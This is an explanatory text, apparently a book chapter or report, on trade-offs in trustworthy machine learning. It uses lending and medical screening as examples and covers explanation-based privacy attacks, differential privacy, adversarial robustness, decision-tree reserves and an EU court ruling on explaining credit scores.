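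The lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, but it could estimate how common wrong refusals are by approving a small random sample of the applicants that the model refuses. If it approved 200 of them and 20% defaulted at a loss of $5,000 each, it would lose about $200,000 on those defaults. The approach is harder to justify in medicine, where it could mean withholding treatment from patients who seem to need it.

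Regulators rely partly on reports from companies and users. Ren and colleagues searched the FDA's database of such reports and the safety notices that companies had issued in 18 European countries. Companies had recalled 8 of the 16 devices that appeared in both sources, so these reports are a warning sign. But 22 of the 43 recalled devices appeared in neither source. One of the most common problems among recalled devices was that people used them in ways the manufacturer hadn't expected, which a test on stored data can't reproduce.

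### Referring uncertain cases to a person

A lender can also use the network to decide only the clear cases. If its limit is a 10% chance of default, it might automatically approve anyone whose predicted chance is below 7%, refuse anyone above 13%, and send the rest to a loan officer. The officer can catch errors in predictions near the limit, but not in those far from it. If a missing record makes an applicant look perfect, the network might give her a 2% chance of default, and the lender would approve her without anyone checking.

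*Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* (2023) examined the scores that an AI system gave to 1,254 breast cancers, on the same 1-to-10 scale as the Swedish trial. About 80% scored 10, but the system confidently missed 26 cancers (2.1%), giving them a score of 1. Under the Swedish rule, only one radiologist would have read each of the 252 mammograms that scored below 10.

A second radiologist wouldn't have caught most of these cancers. Of the 252, 183 were interval cancers, which two radiologists hadn't caught at screening. Screening had found the other 69, but in 21 of those cases only one of the two radiologists had flagged the mammogram. One of the two, picked at random to read each mammogram alone, would have missed about 10 of those 21, or 1% of the cancers found at screening. The Swedish results suggest that the software can more than make up for such misses, but they don't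 rule out that it leaves some women with cancers that a second radiologist would have caught.

Other programs use AI as an extra reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026) describes an earlier study in which two radiologists read every mammogram without seeing the AI's results. Mammograms that the AI scored high enough went to a group discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged them. A confident miss by the AI does no harm here, because the radiologists have read the mammogram anyway, but this also means the AI doesn't reduce the amount of reading they do.

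A cheaper safeguard is to check a random sample of the confident decisions. If the network decides 80,000 loans automatically, a loan officer could review 800 (1%) of them. If none contains a data error, the lender can be 95% confident that such errors affect fewer than 0.4% of automatic decisions.

Referral also works only if the person does better than the model on the referred cases, and a bad prediction can mislead even hospital clinicians.

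### What does the person affected need?

Suppose a lender has done all this and can show that its network wrongly refuses only 1% of good borrowers. That figure is useful to the lender and to a regulator, but a refused applicant can't learn from it whether she is one of the 1%, or whether the credit bureau has mixed up her record with someone else's.

Durán and Jongsma accept that a model's reliability doesn't settle what to do. If a reliable model predicts that a premature baby will develop a dangerous infection, two doctors who both put safety first might still disagree. One might give antibiotics at once, and the other might wait for symptoms because of the side effects.

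Véliz and colleagues worry that an opaque model may already have a value judgment built into it. A recommendation for chemotherapy could depend on how the model weighs a longer life against pain, and the patient can't check whether she would weigh them the same way. Durán and Jongsma suggest that models should rank several treatments and list the risks of each, so that the patient can choose. The doctor would then have to explain the treatments rather than the model.

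Tested performance can take the place of explanation for a patient who has options to choose from. But a borrower who has been refused a loan has no such options, and needs to know which facts counted against her so that she can correct or change them. She can't learn this from evidence about average performance, however strong it is.

*The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare* (2024), a review, reports a common view that decisions with greater consequences have a greater need for explanation. Some of the works it covers argue that a large benefit, or the lack of any alternative, can outweigh this need. In a region with too few doctors, a patient might reasonably prefer an unexplained diagnosis to none. A lender would find it harder to make this argument, because explainable additive models have performed nearly as well as the best opaque ones on consumer credit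 data.

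## Can explaining a model expose the people in its training data?

Explaining why a model refused a loan can help the applicant, but it can also expose the past borrowers whose records trained the model. Every explanation is extra output from the model, so it can reveal information about those borrowers that the decision alone would not.

*Taming the Triangle* (Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model that gives everyone the same answer is perfectly private and easy to interpret, but useless. A useful model has to depend on its training records, and a model that fits them very closely can reveal which records it was trained on.

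### What can leak

Membership inference means working out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. The attacker usually has the record already, but learning that it was used for training can reveal something new about the person. *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data* (Huang, Pawelczyk and Lakkaraju, 2024) gives the example of a model that recommends treatments for one disease. Anyone who learns that a patient's record helped train it also learns that the patient has the disease.

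Attackers can also use explanations to infer personal facts such as income or race. The victim is often the person the explained decision was about, who may not be in the training data. Finally, attackers can use explanations to copy the model. This mainly threatens the owner's trade secrets, but a copy can also help with attacks on people's data.

Membership can show up in an explanation because networks tend to be more confident about the examples they trained on. Suppose a network turns a raw score z into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The effect of a small change in input x is then:

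∂p/∂x = p(1 − p) · ∂z/∂x

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.24 when the network is 60% confident but only 0.0099 when it is 99% confident. A gradient explanation with unusually small numbers is therefore a hint that the record was in the training data.

### Early tests of the risk

In *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019) used six datasets to test whether a model's explanations reveal which records it was trained on. They gave an attacker a set of records, half of them from the training data, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The attacker labeled a record as training data if the numbers in its explanation varied little.

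| Data | Accuracy on training records | Accuracy on new records | Did gradients reveal membership? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shopping histories | 100% | 75% | Yes |
| Texas hospital stays | 98% | 52% | Yes |
| Small photos, 100 categories | 97% | 29% | No |
| Small photos, 10 categories | 93% | 53% | No |
| Diabetic patients | 64% | 61% | No |
| Incomes in the US census | 85% | 85% | No |

The networks trained on data about diabetic patients and census incomes did about as well on new records as on the ones they were trained on, so they had memorized little. No attack on them did better than guessing, even when the attacker knew the right answers. The networks trained on photos had memorized a lot, but their gradients varied so much from one image to the next that the attack failed.

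LIME and SmoothGrad explanations gave the attacker no advantage. Both methods run the model on artificial inputs unlike the training data. Shokri and colleagues argue that if a network has memorized its training records, a good explanation of it should reflect that memorization. These methods may therefore protect privacy only because their explanations leave it out.

The worst leaks came from explanations that return real training cases. One such method returns the training records that most influenced a prediction. It measures a record's influence by removing the record, retraining the model and checking how much the error on the case being explained changes. A record often has a large influence on its own prediction, so someone who submits a training record may get the same record back. If they do, the record must have been in the training data, because the method only returns training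 records.

When each explanation returned five records, this happened for 63% of the diabetic patients in the training data, 21% of the people in the census data and 24% of a set of dog and fish pictures. With only one record per explanation, the figures were 33%, 10% and 16%. The models were logistic regressions, so using a simpler model than a deep network doesn't prevent this kind of leak.

Unusual people were often at greater risk. Children under ten made up 0.2% of the diabetic patients, or about four in each training set of 2,000, and explanations that contained five records each exposed all of them. An attacker who started with no records could recover 1,790 of the 1,800 training pictures, in the processed form the model used, but only 4% to 5% of the records in the two tables of data about people.

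A lender could also expose people in its training data without any attacker. The modified foundation model that averages the outcomes of past borrowers can list the borrowers used for each prediction. Showing that list to an applicant would disclose other people's financial records. The lender could show the list to its own auditors instead.

### What attackers can recover now

Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), compare 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. Thirteen copied models, nine inferred membership, and four reconstructed personal data, with one study counted twice. These are some of the results:

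| What attackers recovered | What they used | What else they needed | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Membership in data on home-equity credit lines | Distance to a counterfactual | The candidate's record | Found 5.1% of members while wrongly flagging 1% of non-members |
| Membership in a photo dataset | Heat maps and similar scores | Many queries and models of their own for comparison | AUROC of 0.915 to 0.931 |
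| A customer's personal data | That customer's SHAP report | Their own access to the same service | Partial recovery, best for the inputs that mattered most |
| Race or sex | Scores for each input | Data from a similar population | More accurate than using predictions alone |
| A copy of a network that reads digits | Gradients | Permission to request them | 95% accuracy after 10 requests, against 1,000 without gradients |

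The attack used on the home-equity data did little better than guessing on several other datasets. The attack that inferred race and sex worked even when the model didn't use them, because other inputs were correlated with them. The photo attack succeeded with LIME and SmoothGrad, which had seemed safe in the earlier tests, so one failed attack doesn't show that an explanation method is private.

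For a simple model, a SHAP report can reveal a person's data exactly. If the model is a weighted sum, the SHAP score for income is:

Φ = weight × (her income − average income)

Suppose the weight on income is 0.5 points per $1,000, the average income is $50,000 and the applicant's SHAP score for income is −5. Her income must be $40,000. Anyone who obtained the report and knew the weight and the average could work this out, so the lender should protect the explanation as carefully as the application itself.

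Withholding explanations doesn't remove the risk. Oksuz and colleagues describe attackers who built their own explanations from a model's predictions and still got part of the advantage that supplied explanations would have given them.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect what comes out of a calculation. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record, and let F be a training procedure that includes some randomness. F is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results:

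Pr[F(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[F(D′) is in S] + δ

Here ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget, and a smaller ε means stronger protection. δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases where the protection fails. If δ is zero, no result can be more than e^ε times as likely with a person's record in the data as without it.

Suppose ε = 1 and someone thinks it 50% likely that a certain borrower is in the training data. Those are odds of 1 to 1. Whatever the model looks like, it can raise the odds by a factor of at most e, or about 2.72. The new probability is at most 2.72/(1 + 2.72), or 73%. The same calculation gives limits for other budgets and starting beliefs:

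| ε | Highest belief, starting from 50% | Highest belief, starting from 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 4 | 98% | 36% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | over 99% |

The usual way to train a network under this limit is DP-SGD, a modified form of ordinary training. At each step, DP-SGD calculates how each example would change the weights, shrinks any change above a set size and adds random noise to the average. This limits how far any single borrower can move the weights, and the noise obscures the remaining effect. But the noise can also hide real patterns, so private networks are usually less accurate.

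Companies often use privacy budgets (ε) above 7, which guarantee almost no privacy. Actual protection can be much stronger, because the guarantee must hold even against an attacker who knows nearly all the training data. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned image networks with differential privacy, attacks that used explanations did little better than guessing, even at ε = 8, and the networks stayed accurate.

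Differential privacy also covers anything computed from the private model alone, so the lender can give out any number of gradient explanations without weakening the guarantee. However, SHAP also uses other applicants' records to compute its averages, and the guarantee doesn't cover those records unless the lender protects them separately. The guarantee also doesn't cover the applicant whose decision the lender is explaining, or prevent anyone from copying the model.

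### What private training does to explanations

Private training makes explanations safer to release, but it may also change them. Manna and Sett (2024), in *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes*, trained three kinds of network to classify chest X-rays as pneumonia, tuberculosis or normal. They trained each one both normally and with DP-SGD, at six privacy budgets from 0.4 to 10. They then compared the heat maps of the private and ordinary versions when both gave the same diagnosis.

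The researchers tested plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM and a gradient-based version of SHAP. With Integrated Gradients and SHAP, more than 45% of pixels counted for the diagnosis in one network's map and against it in the other's, close to the 50% expected by chance. With Grad-CAM, disagreement exceeded their 15% limit on 30% to 40% of the images.

For the remaining maps, they measured how closely the two networks' pixel rankings matched. The average rank correlation was at most 0.32 at every budget. By the measure they used, this means that the two maps agreed on which of two pixels mattered more at most 66% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

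The private networks were nearly as accurate as the ordinary ones in most cases, so a hospital that checked only accuracy wouldn't notice the change. But Manna and Sett report agreement above 50% in only about 70% of cases, which is puzzling because two networks that each get about 95% of images right must agree on at least 90% of them. They may have used a stricter measure of agreement than they describe, or some of the figures may be wrong.

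The comparison also doesn't show that the private maps are unfaithful, since the two networks could reach the same diagnosis in different ways and each map could accurately describe its own network. Even networks that differ only in their random seed can behave differently, so some of the disagreement may not be due to privacy. The result shows that a hospital can't use a private network's explanations to learn how its ordinary network works. If it wants private explanations, it should use the private network for the diagnoses as well.

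*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) cites a study that found more direct damage. In that study, DP-SGD severely reduced the faithfulness of explanations across many kinds of network and data. The evidence is still limited, especially for tables like the lender's. *Optimizing Local Explanations in Private Tree Ensembles* (2026), which builds explanations from the parts of privately trained trees, notes that there is little research on how differential privacy affects explainability.

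Manna and Sett conclude that standard explanation methods don't work well with private networks. They explore local differential privacy instead, which adds noise to each person's data at the source. They also want a physician to review both the diagnosis and the explanation before the patient receives either.

### Adding noise to the explanation

A lender could train its model normally and add noise to each explanation. This can protect the person the explanation is about, which private training can't do. But an explanation with a strong privacy guarantee can't reveal much about her.

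Suppose half of refused applicants missed a payment and the other half have too much debt, and each explanation names one of these reasons. Local differential privacy with ε = 1 requires that no explanation be more than 2.72 times as likely for one applicant as for another. The explanation can name the right reason at most 73% of the time, the same limit as in the membership example, so at least 27% of refused applicants would get the wrong reason.

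Weaker noise does less damage and can still stop some attacks. *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Allana, Dara and colleagues, 2025) tested noise, private training and artificial training data as defenses against attackers who infer personal facts. In the best result, the risk fell by about 49% while the model stayed useful and the explanations stayed good. Oksuz and colleagues report that in one study, masking explanations and adding noise to them reduced membership leaks by 46.5% to 95% and made the explanations at most 3.3% less useful on average. In another study, though, when attackers tried to copy a model, altering the explanations lowered their copy's accuracy by less than one percentage point.

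Noise also makes explanations inconsistent, so an applicant who asks twice may get two different answers. An attacker who asks many times can average the noise away. The lender can avoid both problems by generating each explanation once and storing it. But if only the applicant will see the explanation, the lender has little reason to hide her own data from her, and controlling who can read the explanation does more good than adding noise to it.

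### Are the leaks large enough to matter?

Most of these experiments favored the attacker. In many of them, half the candidate records came from the training data, which is rarely true in practice. Huang and colleagues built an attack that found 31% of the training images in one dataset of food photographs while wrongly flagging 1% of the other images. With equal numbers of members and non-members, about 97% of the flagged images would be members. But if only 1,000 of 100,000 candidates were members, the attack would flag about 310 members and 990 non-members, so about 24% of the flagged images would be members.

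The explanation may also add little to what the prediction already reveals. Oksuz and colleagues stress that a fair test compares an attacker who has the explanation with the same attacker without it, and that many studies change other things at the same time. A version of the photo attack that used no explanations also did much better than older attacks. Shokri and colleagues found no sign that explanations helped an attacker who already knew the network's error on each record.

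But the leak isn't always small. Oksuz and colleagues describe a study of brain recordings in which counterfactuals raised an attack's accuracy from 58% to 77%. On one set of photos, the attack by Huang and colleagues found 15.6% of members at a 1% false alarm rate, while a strong attack based on the network's error found 9.5%.

A low average can also hide serious harm to a few people. On the food photographs, an older attack found only about 1.1% of members at a 1% false alarm rate, hardly better than guessing. The newer one found 31% by using the same kind of explanation more cleverly. At a 0.1% false alarm rate, it still found 21%. If 1,000 of 100,000 candidates were members, about two-thirds of the candidates it flagged at that lower rate would be members. The attacker needed to train comparison models on similar data, which is a real obstacle for an outsider but less of one for a rival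 lender.

Other attacks need no such resources. Anyone who has a person's record can submit it to a service that returns training cases and see whether it comes back. To reconstruct a customer's data from a SHAP report, an attacker needs a copy that was stolen or carelessly shared. This attack works however little the model memorized, and researchers have demonstrated it on services from Google, Microsoft and IBM.

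For the lender, the type of explanation matters more than whether it gives one. Returning past borrowers' records as explanations is dangerous. Scores from a model that does equally well on old and new applicants probably reveal little about past borrowers, although newer attacks may extract more.

A short scorecard is safer still. The lender chooses from roughly 3 × 10²⁶ possible scorecards, so publishing one reveals at most as much about all 100,000 past borrowers together as the answers to 88 yes-or-no questions. Explaining a refusal then reveals nothing further about them, since anyone can work out the points from the published card. This doesn't formally guarantee any one borrower's privacy, because a single unusual borrower could still change a point value from 1 to 2.

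Large interpretable models don't have this advantage. If an endpoint of a decision tree contains only one past borrower, publishing the tree may reveal whether that person repaid. Oksuz and colleagues also describe a study in which an interpretable model built to imitate an opaque one revealed more about who was in the training data than the opaque model did. A lender that publishes a tree should therefore require every endpoint to cover many borrowers, even if this makes the tree somewhat less accurate.

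## Does making a model robust make it easier to explain or less private?

A lender may also need a model that people can't easily trick. Suppose a loan broker discovers that the lender's network is more likely to approve applicants who split large payments into smaller ones. The lender can train the network to resist such tricks, which is called robust training. This can make an image network easier to explain, but it can also make a network reveal more about the people in its training data.

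### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for the weights w that give the lowest average error E on the training examples. Adversarial training looks for the weights that give the lowest average error after an attacker has altered every example in the most damaging way allowed:

min over w of the average, over examples (x, y), of [ max over u of E(x + u, y; w) ], with every |uⱼ| ≤ ε

Here x is the input, y is the right answer, u is the attacker's change, and ε is the most that any single input can move.

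For a deep network, the computer can only approximate the worst change. It holds the weights fixed and changes the input in several small steps that raise the error, trimming the total change if it exceeds ε. Then it adjusts the weights to lower the error on the altered examples. If the search takes ten steps, training needs roughly eleven times as much computation as ordinary training.

Small changes can fool a network because they add up over many input values. Adversarial training therefore discourages a model from relying on many weak clues. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues found this in a simple model that tells handwritten 5s from 7s (*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, 2018). The ordinary version gave some weight to pixels only weakly related to the digit, which the robust version ignored.

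### What robustness costs in accuracy

Faint clues can be genuine, so ignoring them can make a model less accurate. Tsipras and colleagues prove this for an artificial task. A lender might face a version of it in which one strong fact about each borrower, recorded as +1 or −1, points to the right answer 95% of the time. The borrower's transactions also contain 10,000 faint signals, each of which leans towards the right answer by 0.03 on average but varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1.

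A single faint signal is nearly useless, but averaging all 10,000 cancels most of the random variation, leaving a standard deviation of only 0.01. The average has the correct sign 99.9% of the time. If an attacker shifts each signal by 0.06 in the wrong direction, the average's expected value ends up 0.03 on the wrong side of zero, and its sign is correct only 0.1% of the time. The same shift is far too small to change the strong fact from +1 to −1.

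The theorem covers every possible model for this task. If the strong fact is right with probability p, then:

accuracy under attack ≤ p/(1 − p) × (error rate without an attack)

With p = 0.95, the multiplier is 19, so a model that is 99% accurate without an attack can be at most 19% accurate under one. A model that uses only the strong fact is 95% accurate in both cases. More training data wouldn't help, because the conflict between accuracy and robustness is part of the task itself.

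Real tasks may not be like this. People recognize objects accurately and aren't fooled by tiny changes to pixels, so a model that is both accurate and robust may be possible for photographs. Tsipras and colleagues also found that adversarial training can raise ordinary accuracy when training examples are scarce, although it lowered accuracy in their experiments when examples were plentiful.

Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, measured the cost on three sets of images:

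| Images | Training | Accuracy on new images | Accuracy under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faces of 38 people | Ordinary | 98.3% | 2.9% |
| | Adversarial | 96.7% | 77.6% |
| Items of clothing | Ordinary | 92.2% | 4.1% |
| | Adversarial | 90.9% | 68.1% |
| Small photos, 10 categories | Ordinary | 95.0% | 0% |
| | Adversarial | 87.3% | 46.6% |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy on the small photos by almost eight percentage points when there was no attack, and attacks still succeeded more than half the time. These figures are from 2019, and newer methods may do better. Whether the training is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. If a share a of the cases are attacks, the robust photo network is more accurate overall when 46.6a > 7.7(1 − a), or when attacks make up more than about 14% of cases.

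### Why robust networks have readable gradients

Raw gradient maps of ordinary image networks are noisy, but Tsipras and colleagues found that those of robust networks follow the edges and shapes that people see in the image. When they used the gradients to make large changes to an image, the result often looked like a member of another category if the network was robust, but like the original with noise added if the network was ordinary.

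Their explanation is that robust training makes a network ignore small changes that people already ignore. Once the network can't rely on faint patterns across thousands of pixels, it has to use larger patterns, which people can also see. *Adversarially robust segmentation models learn perceptually-aligned gradients* (2022) reports the same effect in networks that label each part of an image as, for example, road, car or sky.

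The review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) pointed out that the early evidence consisted mostly of pictures that looked convincing. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) made a more objective comparison. It used a separate model to estimate how each image would have to change to look more typical of its dataset, and measured how closely the classifier's gradient resembled that change. The resemblance grew as the networks became more robust, peaked at a moderate level of robustness and then declined. On one dataset, the most robust networks were also less accurate. The paper's explanation is that gradients are most readable when a network ignores changes that make a photograph unrealistic but still responds to differences between realistic photographs. A network that is too robust ignores those differences as well.

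A network with a readable gradient can still use a bad rule. The ink beside a skin lesion is large and dark, so a small change to each pixel won't remove it, and adversarial training does little to stop the network from using it. The gradient might show the ink more clearly, which would help an engineer looking for shortcuts. It wouldn't necessarily help a doctor, since heat maps are a poor guide to a network's errors.

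Robust training also doesn't automatically provide a proven limit on how fast the model's output can change, which is the guarantee that makes a local explanation informative. Song and colleagues' network classified 96% of the small photos it was trained on correctly under attack, compared with 47% of new ones. A lender's network may therefore be unstable around a new applicant even if it was stable around the past borrowers it was trained on. Some robust training methods come with a procedure that can prove, for a particular input, that no change up to ε will alter the answer, and a lender could include such a proof with an explanation.

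It is less clear whether any of this applies to loans. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Intersectionality* (Cresswell, 2025) notes that in data other than images, robust patterns often don't match patterns that people recognize, and adversarial training can make explanations less faithful. Tables also have no obvious equivalent of a change to an image that is too small to see. Changing every income by $50 is harmless, but changing one late payment to none should affect the decision, even though it is the smallest possible change to that entry.

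### Robust training can expose the training data

Song and colleagues tested whether robust networks make membership inference easier. Their attacker had to tell training images from an equal number of new ones, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The attacker labeled an image as training data if the network classified it with high confidence. In a stronger version, the attacker altered the image first and checked whether the confidence stayed high.

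The table shows how often the better of the two attacks was right. It includes a variant of adversarial training that penalizes differences between the network's outputs for the original and altered images, instead of training only on the altered ones.

| Images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Variant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faces of 38 people | 55.9% | 68.8% | 65.6% |
| Items of clothing | 57.1% | 64.5% | 58.8% |
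| Small photos, 10 categories | 57.4% | 75.7% | 67.1% |

The networks' robustness explains most of the leak. On the small photos, 96.1% of training images withstood an attack, but only 46.6% of new ones did. Guessing that the images that withstood an attack were training data and the rest were new would be right (96.1% + 53.4%)/2 = 74.7% of the time, almost as often as the best privacy attack. Robust training teaches the network to give the same answer when a training example is changed slightly, so each example has more influence on the finished network.

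The variant leaked less than standard adversarial training on all three datasets, even though it was about as robust on the small photos and more robust on the other two. Leakage therefore depends on the training method as well as on how robust the network is, but all six methods that Song and colleagues tested increased it. The figures somewhat favor the attacker, because the researchers used the confidence cutoff that worked best and assumed that the attacker knew ε.

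Aalto SSG's *Deployment Concerns for ML Systems* (2026), a summary of work by a security research group, proposes that a defense against one problem affects another mainly because of overfitting and memorization. If this is right, a lender should compare how well its network withstands attacks on past borrowers' records and on new ones. A large gap would mean that the robustness doesn't carry over well to new borrowers and that the network may be leaking information about past ones.

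### Does private training make a network fragile?

Differential privacy and robustness both limit how much a small change can matter, but a network can have either property without the other. Differential privacy limits the effect of changing one training record, while robustness limits the effect of changing the input to the finished network.

The evidence on how private training affects robustness is mixed. Cresswell cites research suggesting that DP-SGD, the usual method, slows learning and makes the boundaries between answers less smooth, so a smaller change to the input may be enough to cross one. Two sets of experiments found that private networks were less robust, but another found that private training can make them more robust. Cresswell's review deliberately focuses on harmful interactions, so it doesn't fairly represent how often private training helps.

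Adversarial training and DP-SGD are also awkward to combine. Adversarial training creates altered copies of each example, and DP-SGD has to calculate and limit each example's influence separately. The copies add computation, and the developer has to account for how much of the privacy budget they use.

Aalto SSG describes a way to predict which defenses will work together before anyone tests them. The prediction depends on whether each defense acts on the data, the training or the finished model, and whether a later defense would undo something an earlier one depends on. The method was right about 27 of 30 previously untested combinations. A lender could use it to rule out bad combinations, but would still have to test the one it chose.

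### One small tree or a large reserve

Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, study the same conflict in models that people can read. They prove that the information a decision tree can reveal about its training data is at most proportional to:

(number of endpoints) × log(number of features)

The proof counts the possible trees. With 15 yes-or-no features, there are at most about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ different trees with eight endpoints, so publishing one reveals no more than the answers to 51 yes-or-no questions. With 16 endpoints, the limit rises to 113 answers. Hsu and colleagues' data on defendants scored by COMPAS, the tool for predicting arrests, contain over 108,000 yes-or-no entries, so even the larger tree can reveal only a tiny part of the data. As with a short scorecard, this doesn't guarantee any one person's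 privacy.

A small tree can still be easy to trick. Hsu and colleagues prove this for rule lists, which are trees with a single long branch. For example:

1. If the applicant has no late payments, predict that she will repay.
2. Otherwise, if she uses more than half of her available credit, predict that she will default.
3. Otherwise, predict that she will repay.

Each rule tests one feature, so anyone who can change one entry can send any applicant to rule 1. Let n be the number of past borrowers, n₊ the number who defaulted, and m the number of defaulters whom the list already gets wrong because they meet a rule that comes before the first prediction of default. If an attacker can change one feature per borrower, then:

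increase in error rate ≥ (n₊ − m)/n

If 300 of 1,000 borrowers defaulted and 60 of those had no late payments, the error rate rises by at least 24 percentage points. If rules combine several features, the attacker may need to change more of them.

The theorem applies equally to a false record and a real improvement. A lender wants its decision to change when an applicant really has stopped paying late, and an applicant who asks how to get approved is asking for such a change. The lender should therefore verify any fact that can change a decision by itself. The theorem also doesn't show that simple models are more fragile than deep networks, since the ordinary photo network got every image wrong under attack.

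In experiments on the COMPAS data, Hsu and colleagues let an attacker change one yes-or-no fact about each person. They attacked each tree in the Rashomon set (all the trees nearly as good as the best) separately, and each tree's accuracy dropped by at least 60%.

The proposed defense is to keep many near-optimal trees in reserve and switch when someone attacks the one in use. In another experiment, there were about 846,640 such trees for the COMPAS data. But a spare helps only if it disagrees with the attacked tree. If an attack makes the first tree wrong on 90% of the altered cases, and a spare gives a different answer on only 10% of them, the spare will still be wrong on at least 80%. In the experiments, trees that disagreed more with the best tree tended to withstand attacks on it better.

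Disagreement also makes the reserve reveal more about its training data. Hsu and colleagues trained trees on 100 people's records and gave an attacker up to 200 of the trees. The attacker's software searched for records that fit all of them, so each new tree gave it more information. On the COMPAS data, every one-point drop in the attacker's error came with a rise of about two points in accuracy under attack. In one example, the researchers let the attacker's error fall at most 35% below a baseline. This limit allowed the release of only two COMPAS trees, although robustness kept improving quickly up to about seven.

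The experiment may overstate both the robustness benefit and the privacy risk. The robustness figure is for whichever released tree did best under attack, and a lender wouldn't always know which one that was. With more trees, it is also more likely that one does well by luck. The privacy risk may be overstated because the experiment used only 100 records. Hsu and colleagues prove that changing one of n records leaves every near-optimal tree near-optimal if the allowed margin grows by 2/n. With 100 records, that is two percentage points, as large as the whole margin in this experiment. With 100,000 records, it is 0.002 points, so the set of good trees would reveal much less about whether any one borrower was in the data.

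The lender can also keep its spare trees secret until it needs them, as Hsu and colleagues suggest. But if it publishes each new tree when it switches, it gives away more information every time.

Spare models also gave some protection in a test on animal photographs. Ten networks that shared most of their layers got 97.3% right without an attack. An attack on one cut its accuracy to 44.0%, while the other nine averaged 61.7% on the same altered images. Switching to one of those nine would recover about 18 percentage points on average, but accuracy would still be about 36 points lower than before the attack.

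### Can causal knowledge remove the conflicts?

Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that these conflicts have a common cause. Each demand requires a model to ignore a different kind of change. A private model shouldn't change much if one person's record is removed from the training data. A robust model should keep working when the hospital or the economy changes. A fair model's decisions shouldn't depend on an attribute such as race. An explainable model should ignore irrelevant facts and respond predictably to relevant ones. But ordinary training rewards a model for using anything that predicts the answer, including things it should ignore.

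Binkyte and colleagues propose working out what causes what, then blocking only the harmful connections. In the X-ray example, a chest drain is a result of a collapsed lung, not a cause, so the model should ignore the drain and use the lung itself. The model would do worse on the ordinary test, but they argue that accuracy under changed conditions is the better goal.

They illustrate this with 6,000 artificial patients. The task is to predict who will return to hospital within 30 days, using age group, laboratory results, type of insurance, and a measurement error that differs between hospitals. Older patients in this data have different laboratory results, which is a legitimate reason to predict differently for them. They also have different types of insurance, which the researchers treat as an unfair stand-in for age.

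Adding noise to every input made predictions less accurate, and an attacker could still infer a patient's insurance. A general fairness penalty weakened the unfair link, but it also weakened the link between age and laboratory results. The causal model, which used only the laboratory results and the hospital's identity, did best on accuracy, fairness, privacy and explainability. A method that used less causal knowledge but trained on data from more hospitals did best at a hospital that none of the models had seen.

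The causal model had several advantages, most of which Binkyte and colleagues acknowledge. It was the only model that received the hospital's identity directly, which may explain why it was the most accurate. The explainability score was the share of the variation in predictions due to approved inputs, so a model with only approved inputs was certain to get the maximum score. The fairness and privacy scores both concerned insurance, so dropping that input improved both. The simulation didn't include membership inference or adversarial examples, so it doesn't test the conflict that Song and colleagues found.

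Binkyte and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Tople and colleagues, which found that causal models resist membership inference better and need less noise for the same privacy. Finding the causes is the harder problem. A lender doesn't know for certain whether heavy use of credit causes default or whether losing a job causes both, and a wrong guess could lead the lender to discard useful facts or keep misleading ones. Some conflicts would remain even with perfect knowledge, for example if a fact does affect repayment but society considers it unfair to use.

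### Which demands help or hurt each other

The evidence is much stronger for some of these interactions than for others, and little of it comes from deep networks trained on tables like the lender's.

| Change to the model | Effect | Strength of the evidence | Kinds of model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial training | Usually lowers ordinary accuracy | Strong: many experiments, and a proof for an artificial task | Image networks |
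| Adversarial training | Makes gradients more readable, up to a point | Fairly strong for readability, weak for usefulness | Image networks |
| Adversarial training | Makes membership inference easier | Strong, but the size depends on the method | Image networks |
| Private training | May lower or raise robustness | Weak: experiments disagree | Deep networks |
| Private training | Changes explanations and may make them less faithful | Moderate, with little on tables | Mostly image networks |
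| Releasing explanations | Can reveal training data | Strong for returned training cases, mixed for other types | Simple models and deep networks |
| Using fewer endpoints | Limits what the model reveals about the data as a whole | Strong: a proof | Decision trees |
| Keeping varied models in reserve | Helps against attacks on one of them | Moderate | Decision trees, a few networks |
| Releasing the reserve | Reveals more training data | Moderate: tests on 100 records at a time | Decision trees |

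## What does the law require a decision-maker to explain?

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by another company, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, had rated her as not creditworthy enough. She wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had reached that result. The dispute led to the Court of Justice of the European Union's ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), which now guides how companies in the EU must explain such decisions.

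Dun & Bradstreet told the woman, called CK in the judgment, that it had given "equal weighting" to certain social and demographic facts about her. An Austrian court found in 2019 that this wasn't enough for her to understand her score. A Vienna court that later handled the case saw clear signs that the information was also false. The score the company sent her showed very good credit, but the refusal was based on an assessment that she couldn't pay even €10 a month. So the explanation was probably unfaithful as well as vague.

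The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought the company should disclose its formula, the value it gave CK for each fact, and a year of other scores calculated in the same way, so that CK could check her own score. The Court of Justice instead held that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough. The complexity of the calculation doesn't excuse the company from explaining it.

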